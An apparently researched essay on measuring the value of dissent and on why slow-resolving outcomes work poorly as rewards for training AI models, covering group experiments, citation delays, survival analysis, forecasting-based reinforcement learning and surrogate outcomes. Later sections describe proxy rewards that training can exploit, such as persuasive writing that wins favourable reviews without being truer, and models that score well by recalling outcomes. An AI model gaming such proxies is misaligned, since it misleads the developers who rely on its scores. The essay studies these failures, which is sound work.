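Laboratory groups meet once and have little to lose. In 2001 Carsten De Dreu and Michael West reported two studies that compared minority dissent in working teams with the number of innovations each team produced. Teams with more dissent were more innovative, but only if their members took a large part in decisions. A dissenter can't improve a decision that somebody else has already made. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues caution that such studies rely on people's recollections of how much they disagreed, and so can't establish that dissent caused the innovation.

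Evidence about senior managers is much less favourable. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller, 2018) combined data from 78 articles and concluded that disagreements about a company's strategy were associated with worse decisions and worse company performance. As Rice Business Wisdom's *When Conflict Leads to Worse Outcomes* explains, nearly all of the articles had predicted the opposite, so the researchers' wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the result.

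Samba and colleagues suggest that such disputes damage relationships and lead managers to share less information. A marketing director who is fighting with the operations director may withhold facts that both need. In the pilot experiment, by contrast, disagreement made students share more. The students had no departments to defend and could win a music voucher only if their group found the right answer. But managers may also disagree because their company is failing, so the association probably overstates the harm that dissent does.

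### When the group is already right

The groups in hidden profile experiments nearly always start out wrong, which gives dissent plenty of opportunity to help and little to do harm. Let w be the chance that a group would decide wrongly without dissent. Let g be the chance that dissent corrects a wrong decision, and h the chance that it spoils a right one. The average gain from dissent is then:

gain = wg − (1 − w)h

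If g is 20% and h is 5%, dissent improves decisions only when the group would otherwise be wrong more than a fifth of the time.

Tests with AI agents suggest that h can be large. *Consilience* (2026) describes HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profile tasks on which groups of AI agents repeat many of the mistakes that human groups make. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), no level of dissent helped every model. Making one agent in four adversarial raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 23% to 49% but cut the accuracy of Gemini-2.5-Flash groups from 89% to 31%. By the formula above, the adversarial agent must have spoiled at least 65% of the Gemini groups' right decisions.

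An agent told to be adversarial is closer to a devil's advocate than to a sincere dissenter, and these are only two models. Even so, a developer who rewarded agents for disagreeing regardless of how well the team was doing could easily make a good team worse.

### Holdouts in a research community

Scientific communities may need some members to stay with an unpopular theory, even if most of those members turn out to be wrong. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). In his model, scientists choose between two methods, one of which is better. Each scientist tests the method they currently favour, updates their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and then chooses again.

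When everyone abandons a method, nobody is left to test it. Suppose an old treatment is known to cure 50% of patients and a new one really cures 60%. In its first ten trials, the new treatment has about a 17% chance of curing four patients or fewer. If everyone then gives up on it, they will never discover the mistake. But if it cures four of the ten and a few holdouts run 100 more trials, there is about a 96% chance that its cure rate across all 110 will be above 50%.

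Zollman found that communities settled on the better method more often when scientists saw fewer of one another's results. Strong initial opinions, which take a lot of evidence to change, had a similar effect. Both keep a minority theory under study for longer. But combining the two made things worse, because the scientists went on disagreeing for too long.

He illustrates the danger with stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of over 1,000 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium caused many ulcers.

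The argument for holdouts would stand even if Marshall and Warren had been wrong. If the new treatment in the example cured only 40% of patients, testing it on 100 more people would mean about ten fewer cures. A community that can't tell whether the new treatment is better or worse might reasonably accept that loss, since abandoning a better treatment could deprive patients of it for decades. A vindication label would credit the holdouts only if the treatment turned out to be better, although they would have done the same thing for the same reason either way.

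Other philosophers have questioned how widely Zollman's result applies. In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found that limiting communication helps mainly when a problem is hard, with few scientists, small experiments and little difference between the methods. Large experiments are rarely misleading, so there is less reason to limit who sees their results. Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja changed several of the model's other assumptions and found that the effect of communication depended heavily on them. These criticisms mostly concern communication, but stubborn scientists help in the model for the same reason that limited communication does, so they are probably also most useful on hard problems.

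### Comparing decisions with and without the dissent

If dissent is valuable for its effect on the group, the natural label is:

value of dissent = quality of the group's decision with it − quality without it

In the pilot experiment, wrong dissent was worth 19 percentage points (26% − 7%), or about a fifth of the gap between groups that agreed on a wrong candidate and groups with all the facts. Unlike a simple count of objections, the label can also be negative. If several people dissent at once, it measures only their joint effect, and dividing the credit among them requires another rule, such as the Shapley value.

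No group makes the same decision both with and without a dissenter, so researchers have to compare many similar groups. They would need about 29 groups with a dissenter and 29 without to detect an effect as large as the one in the pilot experiment, at two standard errors from zero. With three people per group and 100-minute sessions, that is 290 hours of participants' time. Detecting an improvement from 50% to 55% would take about 800 groups of each kind.

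Teams of AI agents are much easier to study, because a developer can run the same team many times. In the experiments by Mansuri and colleagues, each agent posts a public answer in every round and may share one of its own documents. A developer could therefore replace a dissenting answer with the majority's answer while leaving the shared documents unchanged. Comparing that run with an unaltered one would separate the effect of the disagreement from the effect of the evidence. The tasks also have to be ones where discussion can help. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning* suggests using tasks that agents solve at least 80% of the time when they have all the facts, but no more than 20% of the time when they have only their own facts.

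The label should also count the time dissent takes. Wrong dissent in the pilot experiment lengthened the average discussion by about ten minutes, or about half an hour of the three members' combined time. At a gain of 19 points per decision, the dissent is worthwhile if making the right choice is worth more than about three hours of one person's time. That is easily true of hiring a pilot but probably not of choosing where to have lunch.

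This approach still requires knowing which decision was best. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues knew because they had designed the candidates, and a benchmark's developer can know too. For a merger or a scientific theory, finding out whether the group chose well may take as long as finding out whether the dissenter was right. The comparison also estimates the average effect of a kind of dissent, so it is more useful for deciding how to set up a committee than for deciding which member deserves a bonus.

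### Manufactured doubt

Some people dissent in order to prevent a decision. Tobacco companies funded research that cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer, and fossil fuel companies helped to do the same for climate change. In *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (2015), Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argue that such dissent can hold science back. Researchers have to spend time answering an endless series of poor objections, and some may avoid a subject or understate their conclusions for fear of attack. Biddle and Leuschner consider dissent harmful if it meets four conditions together:

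- wrongly rejecting the accepted view would probably have severe consequences;
- the dissenting research violates established standards;
- it tries to avoid risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public;
- those two kinds of risk fall mostly on different people.

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann doubt that anyone can reliably identify harmful dissent with criteria like these. People can reasonably disagree about whether a study violates accepted standards, and about which risks matter most. Motives are hard to establish, and someone with a bad motive may still have a good objection. They worry that attempts to suppress bad dissent would also discourage useful critics. They recommend paying more attention to why the public distrusts scientists and to the values behind policy disputes.

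Their concern about false positives is serious, but doubt can do harm even when every individual study is sound. James Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner added a propagandist to Zollman's kind of model, one who shares only the genuine results that happen to favour the worse option. Policymakers who listen to both the propagandist and the scientists can reach the wrong conclusion even while the scientists reach the right one. Judging each study on its merits wouldn't catch this, because the propagandist deceives by leaving studies out.

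Comparing decisions with and without the dissent would count the harm done by the tobacco companies' campaign without requiring anyone to prove bad faith. But nobody can observe how the second half of the twentieth century would have gone without that campaign. Scorers would have to estimate how much sooner governments would have acted and how many more smokers would have quit, and those estimates would be open to the same kind of manufactured doubt.

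## How long vindication takes and what to do with unresolved cases

Wegener's claim that continents move went unsettled for half a century. Anyone scoring dissenters by results needs to know whether waits that long are unusual. Nobody seems to keep a register of dissenting claims and when they were settled. The closest large body of evidence concerns scientific papers that other researchers ignored for years and then suddenly began to cite.

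### Papers that wake up late

Researchers who study publication records call such a paper a sleeping beauty. Early studies found few of them, but those studies set arbitrary thresholds for how long a paper had to go unnoticed and how many citations it had to collect afterwards. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, did without thresholds and scored 22 million papers from the natural and social sciences. Their "beauty coefficient" compares a paper's yearly citations with a straight line that runs from its first year to its best year:

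B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), summed over every year from publication to the best year

Here cₜ is the number of citations and ℓₜ the height of the line in year t. A paper whose citations grow steadily stays on the line and scores zero. If a paper gets no citations until year 10 and then gets 20, the line rises by two a year, so B = 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 18 = 90. If the same burst comes in year 20, B is 190. The awakening year is the one in which the paper falls furthest below the line, which is year 9 in the first example.

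Ke and colleagues found no natural cut-off between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. The scores run continuously from slightly below zero to 11,600, with fewer and fewer papers at higher values. Twelve of the 15 highest-scoring papers took more than 50 years to awaken, including a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson that took 101 years. A scorer therefore can't safely close the remaining cases after any fixed waiting period.

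A paper's eventual recognition often comes from outside its own field. For about 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines, so a poll of the author's own field would have missed much of that recognition.

Most ignored papers stay ignored. In *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research*, Van Raan and Winnink (2019) studied medical papers that at first averaged no more than one citation a year. They counted a paper as awake if it then averaged at least five a year for five years. About one in a thousand of the papers that slept through their first five years woke in the next five. Fewer woke after longer sleeps, with 1,568 papers from 1998–2002 waking after five years and 194 after ten.

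The decline is less steep at longer delays. Among papers from 1980–1984, 291 awoke after five years and 75 after ten. If the number had kept falling at that rate, only about one paper would have awoken after 25 years, but 35 did. This count also leaves out the longest sleepers. Van Raan (2015) noted in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, about an earlier search, that a database that begins in 1980 can only reveal papers from 1980 onwards, so it can't capture a sleep as long as Pearson's, which lasted a century.

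Citations measure recognition, not dissent or truth. The second-highest score in Ke and colleagues' list belongs to a 1958 recipe for making graphite oxide, which was useful to few people until graphene became a popular material. The list also includes a dissent, the 1935 paper in which Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics was incomplete. Citations to it began rising sharply in 1994. But experiments have ruled out the kind of local theory that Einstein hoped would complete quantum mechanics, and physicists cite the paper largely because it drew attention to entanglement. A scorer who treated citations as vindication would credit Einstein for a conclusion that most physicists reject.

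### The wait for a Nobel Prize

A Nobel Prize is better evidence that experts have accepted a claim, and the wait for one has grown. Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *The Nobel Prize delay*, calculated how many prizes came more than 20 years after the discovery:

| Field | Prizes before 1940 | Prizes after 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 11% | 60% |
| Chemistry | 15% | 52% |
| Physiology or medicine | 24% | 49% |

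According to Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research* (2023), the average wait for a Nobel Prize over the previous decade was 30 years in chemistry and 26 in medicine. Some waits are much shorter. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier won the chemistry prize eight years after they developed CRISPR gene editing.

These figures can overstate the time to vindication, because scientists often accept a discovery long before it wins a prize. Syukuro Manabe shared the 2021 physics prize for work on the atmosphere from the 1960s. Scientific American's *Hidden Patterns Show Nobel Prize Science Trends* (2024) explains that this work had become a foundation of modern climate models. Peter Higgs and François Englert, by contrast, had to wait for evidence. They predicted the Higgs boson in the 1960s, physicists at CERN found it in 2012, and the prize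 followed a year later.

The figures can also understate how long vindication takes, because they cover only winners. The committee doesn't give prizes to people it knows to be dead, so a scientist who died before her ideas were accepted is missing from the average. Most laureates also weren't dissenters, and a claim that colleagues reject may take longer to establish than one they haven't tested.

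### What an early check misses

Even if every correct dissenter eventually got a verdict, checking too soon would spoil the labels. Suppose that 10% of dissents will prove right, after delays that average 30 years and follow an exponential distribution. This means that a correct claim has the same chance of vindication each year, however long it has already waited. The share of all dissents that have proved right after t years is:

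0.10 × (1 − e^(−t/30))

Out of 1,000 dissents, 100 are right, and a five-year check finds 15 of them, or 1.5% of all dissents. The scorer marks the other 985 as not valuable, including 85 that are right. This negative label provides almost no information, since 8.6% of the dissents that receive it are right, compared with 10% of all dissents.

Waiting longer helps, but much less if the delays have a heavier tail, meaning that extremely long waits are more common. The table compares the exponential distribution with one in which the share of correct dissents vindicated by year t is t/(t + 27.6). I chose the constant so that the two agree at five years.

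| Years since the dissent | Vindicated so far, exponential | Vindicated so far, heavier tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 15% |
| 10 | 28% | 27% |
| 30 | 63% | 52% |
| 60 | 86% | 68% |
| 100 | 96% | 78% |

Ten years of data would barely distinguish the exponential distribution from the heavier-tailed one. After a century, the scorer would still be missing 4% of the correct dissents under the exponential distribution and 22% under the heavier tail. With the heavier tail, a correct claim that has already waited a long time is also likely to wait much longer. After 30 years, it needs another 58 to have an even chance of vindication, compared with 21 under the exponential distribution. The medical papers from the early 1980s look more like the heavier tail.

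The average delay isn't enough to choose a waiting period, because a few extremely late cases can raise the average of a heavy-tailed distribution even if many cases resolve early.

The cases that resolve early are also a biased sample. If 100 correct dissents are on subjects where vindication takes three years on average, and another 100 are on subjects where it takes 60, then after five years about 81 of the first group and 8 of the second will have been vindicated. A model trained on those labels could learn to favor subjects that are quick to check, even though the dissenters in both groups were right.

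Leaving unresolved cases out, as Community Notes does with notes that never get a verdict, avoids marking them wrong but can bias the results in the dissenters' favor. For example, suppose dissenters warn that 100 different banks will each fail within ten years, and each warning has a 10% chance of coming true. After five years, about five banks have failed and the other warnings are still unresolved, so the dissenters have a perfect record on resolved cases.

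### Estimating the outcome and the delay together

Statisticians call an unresolved case censored. The standard way to handle such cases is survival analysis, which uses each case for as long as it was observed. Medical trials use this method when they end while some patients are still alive.

For example, a scorer in 2026 might have 100 dissents from 2016 and 100 from 2021. Three in each group proved right within five years, and four more of the older group did so in the next five. A plain count gives 10 out of 200, or 5%. Survival analysis treats the first and second five years after a dissent separately. After the first five years, 194 of the 200 dissents remained unvindicated. Only the 97 remaining dissents from 2016 have been followed for another five years, and 93 of them remained unvindicated. Multiplying 194/200 by 93/97 gives 93%, so the estimated share that prove right within ten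 years is 7%. This assumes that the newer dissents resemble the older ones, and it gives no estimate beyond ten years.

Going further requires a model of the delay. Online advertisers have worked on this because they face the same problem on a shorter timescale. They want to predict which users will buy something, but a purchase can come up to a month after the advertisement (Chapelle, 2014, *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*). Recent data therefore count some future buyers as people who didn't buy. Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017) note in *Display advertising* that ignoring the delay makes the estimated purchase rate too low.

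Chapelle's solution was to train two models together. One estimates p, the chance that a user will ever buy. The other estimates the delay, which he assumed to be exponential, with an average of m days. The probability of seeing no purchase after e days is then:

1 − p + p × e^(−e/m)

The first part, 1 − p, covers users who will never buy, and the rest covers those who will buy but haven't yet. Training adjusts p and m to best fit both the purchases and the cases with no purchase so far. The advertiser then keeps the model of p and discards the model of the delay, as *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) explains.

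In the earlier example, where p = 10% and the average delay is 30 years, this method gives a dissent that is still unvindicated after five years an 8.6% chance of eventually being proven right. After 60 years the chance is 1.5%. A scorer could record those probabilities instead of zero.

Other researchers have relaxed Chapelle's assumptions. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for the Entire Space Conversion Rate Prediction* (2020) divides the delay into daily slots, plus one for anything later, so it doesn't have to assume a shape for the distribution. Yasui and Fujita (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, weight training examples differently to make up for the missing purchases, and their method beat an existing one in offline and live tests. In the dissent example, where a five-year check finds 15% of the correct cases, each one found would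 count as about 6.5 correct cases, though this weight would be wrong if the 15% were wrong.

### How many silent cases will never resolve

None of these methods can establish from early data how many of the unresolved cases will never be resolved. The table shows three possibilities for 10,000 dissents, all with exponentially distributed delays.

| Share that will ever prove right | Average delay | Proved right after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
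|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.6 years | 35 | 99 | 154 |
| 10% | 30 years | 33 | 95 | 154 |
| 50% | 160 years | 31 | 93 | 154 |

The rows differ by less than chance alone would produce, yet the number of dissenters who are eventually right is 500 in the first row and 5,000 in the last. A model will still produce an estimate, but it will depend mostly on the assumed shape of the delay.

An advertiser can wait a few months and count the purchases, but a scorer of dissent may have to wait several generations, and a developer with a model in training can't wait at all. Long records help because decades without a new vindication suggest that few are left to come. They can still mislead, since anyone who had dismissed Pearson's paper in 1990 would later have been proved wrong. It is more honest to leave unresolved cases unresolved and show how the scores change under several assumptions about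 the share that will never resolve. If a dissenter looks valuable only when that share is small, the record doesn't yet support a reward.

### The cost of checking

How long vindication takes depends heavily on how hard the claim is to check. Even in mathematics, where people can check a proof line by line, two famous conjectures settled in 2026 had been open for decades.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He came to believe that the number could grow only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved this. The model's proof gives arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for a fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of n. Outside mathematicians had checked the proof before the announcement, so nearly all of the 80-year delay was the time it took to find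 the argument.

The consensus that Erdős's unit distance conjecture was true probably lengthened the search for a counterexample. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), Thomas Bloom suggests that most people who worked on the problem had tried to prove Erdős right. Timothy Gowers writes that it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. Someone who doubted it in 1990 but had no counterexample would have waited 36 years to be proven right, however easy the final check was.

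The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1884 in two dimensions and 1939 in general, is the claim that if a map built from polynomials passes a certain test for never folding or crushing space around any point, another polynomial map can reverse it. In July 2026 mathematicians using the AI model Claude Fable found a map in three dimensions that passes the test but sends three points to the same place, so nothing can reverse it. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calls the verification "extremely quick", though he thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the example. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, date their machine-checked verification to the day of the announcement.

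Even within mathematics, some results take more work to check than others. The Jacobian counterexample fits in a social media post. A computer-checkable version of the unit distance proof in *Beyond the Library* (2026) takes 14,831 lines of code and still assumes two older theorems. Mistaken proofs can also be hard to detect. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* (2026) recounts that the famous mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner each claimed to have proved the Jacobian conjecture, but others later found subtle errors in their arguments.

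Moral and political disputes have no comparable check. Two people who agree on how many jobs raising the minimum wage would eliminate can still disagree about whether to raise it, so a very large share of cases could remain unresolved forever.

Sometimes it is unclear when a moral dispute ended, even if almost everyone now agrees about it. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a petition against slavery. Pennsylvania passed a gradual abolition law 92 years later, in 1780, and the United States abolished slavery, except as punishment for crime, 177 years later, in 1865. Those are the dates when lawmakers acted, and the petitioners' argument was just as good in 1688.

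## Why slow outcomes fail as a reward in reinforcement learning

A developer who wants to reward a model for dissent that later proves right needs to know the outcome while the model is still in training, whereas someone scoring historical dissenters can leave a case open for decades. Such rewards already work for claims that settle within days or weeks.

### A loop that waits for the news

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, trained AI agents on events that resolved the next day. Their system repeats these steps daily:

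1. At 20:00, it gives the agent yes-or-no questions about the following day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F.
2. The agent searches the web at least once and states a probability. It attempts each question four times.
3. The system stores every search, result and forecast.
4. At 20:30 the next day, it looks up what happened and adds a reward to each stored attempt. The reward is the Brier score with a minus sign, so higher is better.
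5. It updates the model to make the better attempts more likely.

The update depends on comparing attempts at the same question. Suppose the four attempts put the chance of an event at 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%, and the event happens. The rewards are −0.81, −0.64, −0.36 and −0.16, and their average is about −0.49. Training makes the last two attempts more likely and the first two less likely.

A developer interested in dissent doesn't need to switch to the relative score, because this kind of training already rewards correct disagreement exactly as much. If the consensus was 10%, the relative score would add 0.81 to all four rewards and leave the gaps between them unchanged.

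The system produces about 2,047 questions a day and keeps 500 that are spread more evenly across subjects. Han and colleagues trained three small open models for eight days, then tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose over the eight days, and Brier scores improved. All three models also did better on a separate benchmark that included multiple-choice and numerical questions.

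Even with a one-day wait, the system discarded about 36% of the questions because it couldn't find their answers on schedule. The agents could also look up prediction market prices, so some of the improvement may come from learning to copy those prices.

### Replaying recent events

Developers can avoid the wait by using past events that are too recent for the model to know about. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) gave a model news from before a certain date and asked about events in the following days or weeks. They trained it on 5,120 questions in batches of 32, which makes 160 updates. Waiting two weeks for live results at each update would have taken about six years. The model's Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions improved from 0.247 to 0.179, while a model about seven times larger scored 0.211.

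In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) also considered live events too slow for training. They turned about 248,000 news articles into OpenForesight, a set of about 52,000 questions. Most of the questions ask for a name or place, such as who will become Ukraine's prime minister, because a model can often guess a yes-or-no answer correctly despite bad reasoning. Training made a model with 8 billion parameters competitive with much larger ones.

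The reward affected how willing the model was to suggest unlikely answers. When the reward was based only on a version of the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding a bonus for a correct answer reduced this to about 4%. A developer who wants a model to propose improbable ideas may need a similar bonus.

### Learning from delayed consequences

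*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) tested longer delays in a simulation where an AI agent buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over 90 days. If a restaurant's delivery falls short, the restaurant orders less in later weeks. The agent can prevent this by paying extra for emergency supplies.

For training, the researchers restored recorded games at a point between Day 60 and Day 85 and had the model finish each one four times. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it made more profit than the recorded game and 0 otherwise. That one reward applied to everything the model wrote over 5 to 30 simulated mornings. In 8 of the 16 groups, all four attempts earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them.

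After only four updates, the model behaved more consistently in a business it hadn't seen. It withdrew customers' protection against shortages 1.0 times per quarter, down from 5.8, and lost more than $10,000 in one of 12 quarters, down from three. Profit improved by an estimated $1,489 per quarter, but the standard error was $1,133, so the improvement could easily be chance. The model still lost money on average.

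So a model can learn something from a single bit of feedback that arrives late. But Bansal and colleagues didn't have to wait 90 days for that feedback, and they could replay the same morning with the same random events. In a dispute like the one over continental drift, researchers have to wait for the outcome and can't replay the events.

### What a thirty-year delay does

Reinforcement learning repeatedly updates a model using rewards for its latest attempts. A 90-day project has time for about 90 rounds if the outcomes that determine the rewards take one day to arrive, three if they take 30 days, and none if they take 30 years. Asking thousands of questions at once provides more labels per round but doesn't increase the number of rounds.

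Developers will also have replaced the model long before the label arrives. Chandak and colleagues point out that any fixed set of forecasting questions loses value as developers adopt newer models whose training data extend past it. Developers have a strong incentive to switch. Bansal and colleagues gained about $2,944 by switching to a later version of their base model, nearly twice the gain they estimated from training, though the two gains were measured on different tests.

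A reward that arrives in 2056 for an argument written in 2026 would have to train a newer model, which probably wouldn't have written the same argument. If the newer model is 1% less likely than the original model to choose each of 1,000 words, it is about 1/23,000 as likely to write the whole text. Rewarding that text would do little to improve the newer model's reasoning. The developer could instead ask the newer model the old question, but it may already know the answer.

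The label also contains very little information. If 10% of dissents prove right, a yes-or-no verdict carries 0.47 bits on average. Training has to apply that one verdict to the entire argument, so Wegener's good and bad reasons for continental drift would have earned the same reward. Rubrics can score the parts separately, but then the reward comes from a judge's opinion and not from the outcome.

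Finally, too few cases resolve. In the earlier example with an average delay of 30 years, about 15 of every 1,000 dissents were vindicated within five years. At that rate, a developer would need to record over 330,000 dissents to get as many vindications as Turtel and colleagues had training questions. Judging even a single dissenter could take 84 resolved cases.

### How much delay costs in theory

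Learning theorists have calculated the cost of delay in a simple setting. In each round, a learner chooses which of K advisers to follow, and each adviser's advice turns out to have a loss between 0 and 1. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the adviser who did best overall. If the learner sees every adviser's loss, but always d rounds late, the lowest regret it can guarantee over T rounds is of the order of:

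√((d + 1) × T × ln K)

Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues credit this result to Weinberger and Ordentlich in *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (2016). Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy give the same bound in *Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays* (2025).

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) describes a method that achieves this regret. With a delay of two rounds, three separate learners take turns, so the first handles rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on. Each learner knows the result of its previous turn before its next one, but it learns from only a third of the rounds. Without delay, a learner's regret over n rounds is about √(n ln K). With a delay of d rounds, each of the d + 1 learners handles T/(d + 1) rounds, and adding up their regrets gives the formula above.

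The table applies the formula to a 90-day project with ten advisers and one question a day, ignoring the constant factor.

| Delay | Successive updates | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | about 90 | 20 |
| 30 days | 3 | 80 |
| 30 years | 0 | 1,507 |

A learner can lose at most 90 in 90 rounds, so a bound of 1,507 is no guarantee. The learner would need about 230 days without delay, and about 6,900 years with a 30-year delay, to reduce average regret to 0.1 per question. Asking more questions each day wouldn't shorten that time in the worst case, because the number of unanswered questions would grow just as fast.

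The worst case may be too pessimistic, since it lets the advisers' relative performance change in whatever way hurts the learner most. Joulani and colleagues show that if outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution, delay adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. Roughly, the learner waits out the delay once and then learns at the normal speed. If the habits that make someone a good dissenter stay the same for generations, a 30-year delay might slow learning by decades rather than millennia. That could be acceptable for an academy of sciences, but not for a developer training a model.

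For delays that vary, *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays* (Quanrud and Khashabi) proves a bound of order √D, where D is the sum of all the delays and a prompt result counts as 1. Suppose a learner answers one question a day, 990 results arrive promptly, and ten take 30 years. Then D is about 110,600 and √D is about 333. A learner that ignored the ten slow questions would have a bound of about 31 on the others and could lose at most 10 more on the slow ones. Ignoring slow questions is therefore sensible if every question matters equally, but it defeats the purpose if the slow ones are the reason for training.

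### Replaying old disputes

A model trained on modern text already knows how famous disputes, such as the one over continental drift, ended. This is a problem for a developer who tries to use historical cases to avoid waiting for slow outcomes.

Less famous cases can have the same problem. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a July 2020 headline about Kodak's shares tripling after a loan to make drug ingredients. Training data often include both the original news and later articles about the market's reaction, so a model can appear to forecast the reaction when it is remembering it. The paper proposes a test that gives the model only a company and a date. If the model still predicts a direction, it must be relying on memory.

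Even a vague memory can greatly improve a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, assume that memory pulls a forecast some fraction w of the way from the model's honest estimate towards the true outcome. If the honest forecast has a Brier score of b, the improvement is:

b × w × (2 − w)

A model that moves halfway (w = 0.5) gets 75% of the benefit of knowing the answer outright.

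Memory of outcomes is especially misleading when scoring dissent. Suppose the consensus and the model's honest forecast are both 10%, and memory moves the model's forecast halfway to the outcome. If the event happened, the model forecasts 55% and its squared error is about 0.61 lower than the consensus's. If it didn't, the model forecasts 5% and its error is less than 0.01 lower. Memory therefore helps 81 times as much when the consensus was wrong, so a model that faintly remembers what happened could appear highly skilled at dissent.

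Developers often check whether a model has memorised answers by comparing its scores on events before and after its training data end. Zhang and Stadie applied a similar check to five leading models, using only events from after that cutoff, which the models couldn't have memorised. The check still flagged four of the five, probably because models know more about the period near their cutoff. Scores alone can't distinguish this legitimate knowledge from memorised answers. Zhang and Stadie instead look for a sudden jump at the cutoff, or compare the model with a similar one that can't have seen the answers. They found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models that the usual comparison would have flagged as suspicious.

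That is encouraging for replays of recent events. For continental drift, however, the comparison model would have to be trained on text written before geologists accepted the idea. Zhang and Stadie note that a model with a training cutoff before every test question would be too outdated to substitute for the model being tested.

Telling a modern model to ignore what happened later doesn't work well either. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models can't reliably determine whether a fact they have learned dates from before or after a given day. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) tested models on historical facts they had already learned, and its results also suggest that such instructions work poorly.

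Leaks can damage training as well as testing. Over 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues' system selected contained the answer in their text. Training a model on unfiltered questions made it worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

### Short-term stand-ins

Economists and medical researchers often can't wait for long-term outcomes, so they use surrogates, which are early results that predict those outcomes. A cancer trial might measure tumour size instead of survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early results into one prediction of the long-term outcome.

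Researchers tested whether early results could be used to estimate the long-term effect of a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results for one location, Riverside, and used data from three other locations to learn how early employment, earnings and benefit payments predicted later employment. Six quarters of early results were enough to estimate the programme's effect over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate.

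A developer could try the same with dissent. Suppose that, among past dissents, an independent replication within three years raises the chance of eventual vindication by 30 percentage points, and a favourable review raises it by 5. If a new training method increases replications by 10 points and favourable reviews by 20, the predicted gain in vindication is:

0.10 × 30 + 0.20 × 5 = 4 percentage points

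This relies on what Athey and colleagues call surrogacy: cases with the same early results and background must have the same chance of long-term success, whether or not they involve the new training. If the training teaches a model to write more persuasively, it may win favourable reviews for claims that are no more likely to be true, and the prediction will be too high. Nobody can detect this error from the data needed to build the index. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of surrogates that have matched long-term results in several studies, but for dissent that would take generations.

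The index also requires that early results predict later ones in the same way for old and new cases. A replication in 1950 may have meant something different from one that an AI system completes overnight. Papers that nobody notices for 50 years may also have no early results to use.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that surrogates can also fail when the whole long-term effect passes through them, because something unmeasured may influence both the surrogate and the long-term outcome. For instance, a famous dissenter may both get more attention early on and be judged more favorably later. In the worst case, a change improves the surrogate but harms the outcome, as when a change to a website increases users' activity this week but drives them away within a year.

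Bansal and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a model with rewards for restocking individual items well. Its daily scores rose, but its 90-day profit fell. The daily score left out costs that linked one day to the next, such as delivery fees and shared cash. A surrogate can be good enough for measuring a programme and still be a poor reward, because training reinforces any behaviour that raises it.

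### A model that predicts vindication

Another option is to train a second model on historical dissents to predict which ones will later be proven right, then use its predictions as the reward. The reward would arrive within seconds, and the predictor could learn patterns that nobody had thought to put in a rubric.

But the predictor can use only the information available today. Turtel and colleagues warn that a model used as a judge can pass on its own biases, whereas a real outcome provides new evidence. A predictor trained on settled cases would also learn from a skewed sample, because those cases overrepresent dissents that people remember and dissents that resolved early.

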